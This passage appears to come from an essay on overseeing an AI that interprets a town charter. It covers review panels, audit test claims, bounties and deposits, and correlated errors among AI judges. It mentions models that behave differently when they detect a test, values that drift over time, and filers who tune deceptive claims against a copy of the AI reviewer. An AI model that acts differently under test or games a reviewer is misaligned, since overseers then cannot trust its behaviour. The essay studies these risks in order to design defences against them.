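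The most promising arrangement combines an AI system that checks the paperwork, a human panel that decides, and an auditor who slips test claims with known answers into the panel's work. If the panel upholds 5 of 100 baseless test claims, its error rate on such claims is roughly 5 percent, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent.

The panel should also be limited to asking whether the charter permits a ruling, leaving the choice among permitted readings to the interpreter. If it overturned every ruling it would have decided differently, it would in effect replace the interpreter. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests a similar standard for human judges, using AI to check whether a judge's decision is a plausible extension of earlier cases.

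### What challengers can see

The interpreter should publish its reasons with each ruling and list the readings it rejected. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that AI legal interpretation can present a value judgment as an empirical fact and exclude the rival readings that a dispute depends on. If the interpreter had to list those readings, a challenger could see whether it had considered hers.

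Published reasons may not reveal why a system reached its result, so challengers also need logs. Chan gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The town's log should record which version of the interpreter made each ruling and what instructions it had. Chan describes a possible method, hardware-signed attestation, that would let outsiders verify that the published instructions match the ones in use, though it might make the system slower.

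Challengers should also be free to test the interpreter on paired cases that differ in one detail. For instance, someone could submit 200 disputes in which the council is at fault for a late notice, and the same 200 with a private landlord in place of the council. If the charter treats councils and private landlords alike, the rulings should match.

Some mismatches would occur anyway because models are sensitive to wording, so the challenger would need to measure how often rephrasing alone changes the ruling. Suppose the ruling changes in 8 percent of pairs when she only rephrases the facts, but in 30 percent when she replaces the council with a landlord. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large in 200 pairs of each kind. If most of the changes favoured the council, she would have good evidence of bias towards it, even if every ruling looked defensible on its own.

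Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so challengers should use realistic cases and compare the results with real rulings. The town would have to remove residents' private details from the logs before publishing them, and promise not to sue or ban people for testing within the rules.

### What to pay when nobody lost money

The interpreter's email ruling may cause each resident almost no loss, leaving no recovery for a challenger to share. Suppose investigating a departure costs $30,000. Reimbursing that cost only when a claim succeeds would leave challengers with the same shortfall as fee-shifting, so people with no other reason to challenge the interpreter would need a bounty.

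With a fixed bounty of $50,000, a $100 filing cost and a 90 percent chance of winning, a challenger would gain about $45,000 on average. A published scale would make the amount less arbitrary. It might offer perhaps $5,000 for an isolated error and $50,000 for a reading that affects many rulings. Only the first detailed report should earn the bounty, much as the first-to-file bar limits duplicate fraud suits. The interpreter should also have to correct every ruling that rests on the same error. Otherwise, the town will have paid to learn of a departure without ending it.

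The interpreter's operators might withdraw a ruling just before the panel decided against it. If they did so in half of the cases they would otherwise lose, and the challenger received nothing for those cases, she would lose $7,600 on average instead of gaining about $15,000. The scheme should therefore follow the catalyst theory and pay her when her claim prompts the correction. The panel would still have to confirm that the claim had merit, because otherwise the operators could concede a friend's baseless claim so that he could collect the reward.

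### Who funds it

Neither the interpreter nor its operators should control the reward money. The charter could set aside a fixed share of the town's revenue and put independent trustees in charge of it. The operators could also pay a charge for each departure the panel confirms, and a smaller one if they correct the error first. That would give them a reason to correct errors early without letting them decide whether the challenger gets paid.

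If the charter creates the reward fund, the interpreter could weaken the scheme by reading the clauses that create it narrowly, much as some scholars think judges have done with rewards that brought them more work. So the panel, rather than the interpreter, should decide disputes about the scheme.

The trustees need reserves as well. At $50,000 each, 90 successful claims in a year would cost $4.5 million. If the fund ran out, the trustees should pay approved claims from the next year's money. If those claims lapsed instead, someone who wanted to protect the interpreter could exhaust the fund with baseless claims early in the year.

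### A flood of cheap claims

Suppose that the panel upholds 90 percent of sound claims and 5 percent of baseless ones. With a $50,000 bounty and a $100 filing cost, a baseless claim is worth $2,400 on average to the person who files it:

0.05 × $50,000 − $100 = $2,400

Anyone with an AI system that can write plausible claims now has reason to file thousands. Suppose the panel receives 10,000 baseless claims and 100 sound ones. If it rejects 95 percent of the baseless claims, it still upholds 500 of them, along with 90 sound ones, so about 85 percent of the 590 awards are wrong. The fund pays out $29.5 million, of which $25 million goes to people who found nothing. Worse, the interpreter has to change 500 rulings that the charter permitted.

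Cutting the bounty to $2,000 would make baseless claims unprofitable. But a sound claim would then earn only $1,700 on average, far less than the $30,000 cost of an investigation.

A deposit that challengers forfeit if they lose works better. A baseless claim loses 95 percent of the time, so a deposit of about $2,530 ($2,400 ÷ 0.95) would cancel its expected profit of $2,400. A sound claim would still bring in about $44,650 on average, before the cost of investigating. The right deposit depends heavily on how often the panel accepts baseless claims.

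| Baseless claims the panel upholds | Average profit without a deposit | Deposit that removes it | Wrong awards per 10,000 baseless claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | $400 | $404 | 100 |
| 5 percent | $2,400 | $2,526 | 500 |
| 10 percent | $4,900 | $5,444 | 1,000 |
| 20 percent | $9,900 | $12,375 | 2,000 |

These figures assume that filers choose baseless claims at random. A filer could instead generate many drafts and submit only the most convincing. If those claims fooled the panel 15 percent of the time, she would earn an average of about $5,250 per claim despite the $2,530 deposit. The danger is greater with an AI reviewer, because she could test drafts on her own copy of the same model until one succeeded. The auditor should therefore set the deposit using test claims written to deceive the panel.

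The break-even deposit also does little to stop someone who wants to overwhelm the panel for political reasons. With a $2,530 deposit, filing 10,000 baseless claims would cost about $35,000 on average, although filing them all at once would require $25 million in deposits. A $5,000 deposit would raise the average cost to $23.5 million, while reducing the average value of a sound claim by only about $250.

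However, a larger deposit shuts out more people. The main obstacle for an honest challenger is having $2,530 that she can afford to lose, and many of the tenants whom the fairness clause protects may not have it. The odds matter less, because she could expect to gain over $22,000 from filing even if she thought her claim had only a 50 percent chance of being sound.

Waiving the deposit for poorer residents would reopen the loophole. An organiser could pay 1,000 of them to lend their names and make up to $2.4 million, less whatever she paid them. It would be safer for an independent office to read claims from people who cannot pay, and put up the deposit for those it finds credible. Charities could do the same.

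The panel could also refund the deposit when a losing claim was reasonable. If it mistakenly refunded the deposits on 20 percent of the baseless claims it rejected, the break-even deposit would rise to about $3,160. Forfeited deposits should not go to the panel, because it would then profit from rejecting sound claims.

### Planted faults and one-sided incentives

An engineer who can alter the interpreter could plant a fault, tell a friend where to look and split the $50,000 reward. Charging the operators $60,000 for each departure would make this unprofitable for them as a group, but an individual engineer could still profit. Banning insiders from the scheme would exclude the people most likely to know about secret instructions. Instead, the trustees could hold back part of each payment for a year, use the logs to trace who introduced the fault, and reclaim the money if the challenger was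 involved.

Operators could also pay a challenger to drop a sound claim, so the panel should decide every filed claim, even if the challenger withdraws it.

Another weakness is that the scheme pays people to allege departures but nobody to defend correct rulings. The operators might defend them, but they might instead concede to avoid the expense, and the panel would then hear only the challenger's side. Suttle and Lillis note that the old principle of hearing both sides rested partly on the belief that it helps a judge reach the right answer. The town could employ an advocate on a fixed salary to argue that the charter permits the challenged ruling.

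The reward program could also pay outsiders for successful rebuttals, perhaps $1,000 from each forfeited deposit. People would then have reason to look for weak claims, and they could use AI to examine thousands of them as cheaply as others wrote them. The program would have to pay only for rebuttals that raised something the panel had not already noticed. Otherwise, people would attach a standard objection to every claim and collect whenever a claim failed.

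### Gradual change through small wins

Private suits have extended the False Claims Act to conduct its drafters never considered, and paid challengers could likewise change a charter's meaning. Suppose landlords finance most of the claims about the fairness clause. They would choose cases in which the interpreter had been slightly too generous to tenants. Each correction might be right, but nobody would be correcting errors that favored landlords. After 50 such claims, the interpreter could treat tenants less fairly than the charter requires, even if no single decision looked like a departure.

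Forethought's paper suggests that an institution ask a less-informed copy of an AI system to examine what a more experienced version now believes. If an accurate summary of those beliefs makes the less-informed copy confident that the later version has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken, the later version's values have probably drifted. The town could keep a copy of the interpreter from the day it adopted the charter, and run that copy and the current version on the same 200 test cases every year. If they disagreed on 12 cases and no amendment explained the change, the panel should investigate even if nobody had filed a claim.

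The older copy might contain errors that challengers had since exposed, so the panel would have to examine each difference. Precedent also helps residents predict how the interpreter will rule. The panel could limit the disruption to precedent by applying each finding to only one ruling and requiring a fuller hearing before it became a general rule.

### When the reviewer shares the interpreter's errors

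An AI reviewer may approve a departure because it misreads the charter in the same way as the interpreter. Using a different developer's model may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers for which they already knew which was better. The three models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 would mean identical errors. For n judges with an average error correlation of r, the number of independent judges they are worth is:

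n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For these three models, that is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4.

In the worked example, the town might try to reduce wrong awards by requiring a second reviewer to confirm each one. If each reviewer wrongly upheld 5 percent of baseless claims and their errors were independent, 25 out of 10,000 baseless claims would succeed instead of 500. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, about 291 would succeed, and a baseless claim would still be worth about $1,350 without a deposit. The calculation is illustrative because Hossain and colleagues did not test rulings under a charter.

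Earlier studies also found that models share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models, and for models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues, however, found little difference between leading models from the same developer and those from different ones, so the benefit of changing developers is uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and another kind of AI judge were correlated too, but its data could not show why.

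Adding weaker models to the group brings in more independent views but does not necessarily improve its decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the group went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of the larger group was right 91.5 percent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 percent on their own.

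Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and their shared mistakes. The town could choose AI reviewers this way, by comparing their errors on the auditor's test claims with the interpreter's. It should still leave the final decision to people. The panel could read a random sample of the claims that the AI reviewers unanimously rejected, since an error they all shared would otherwise go unnoticed there.

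Challengers who use AI to search for departures may all miss the errors that their tools share with the interpreter, and the town would wrongly conclude that the interpreter was following its charter. To check for this, the auditor could add invented rulings to the published record, each containing a known departure and involving no real residents, and pay the usual bounty to whoever found them. If challengers found 12 of 20 invented departures, or 60 percent, and also exposed 90 real ones, a rough estimate of the total number of real departures would be 150. That estimate would be too low if the real departures were harder to find than the invented ones, so people should write the invented rulings without help from the AI models that challengers use.
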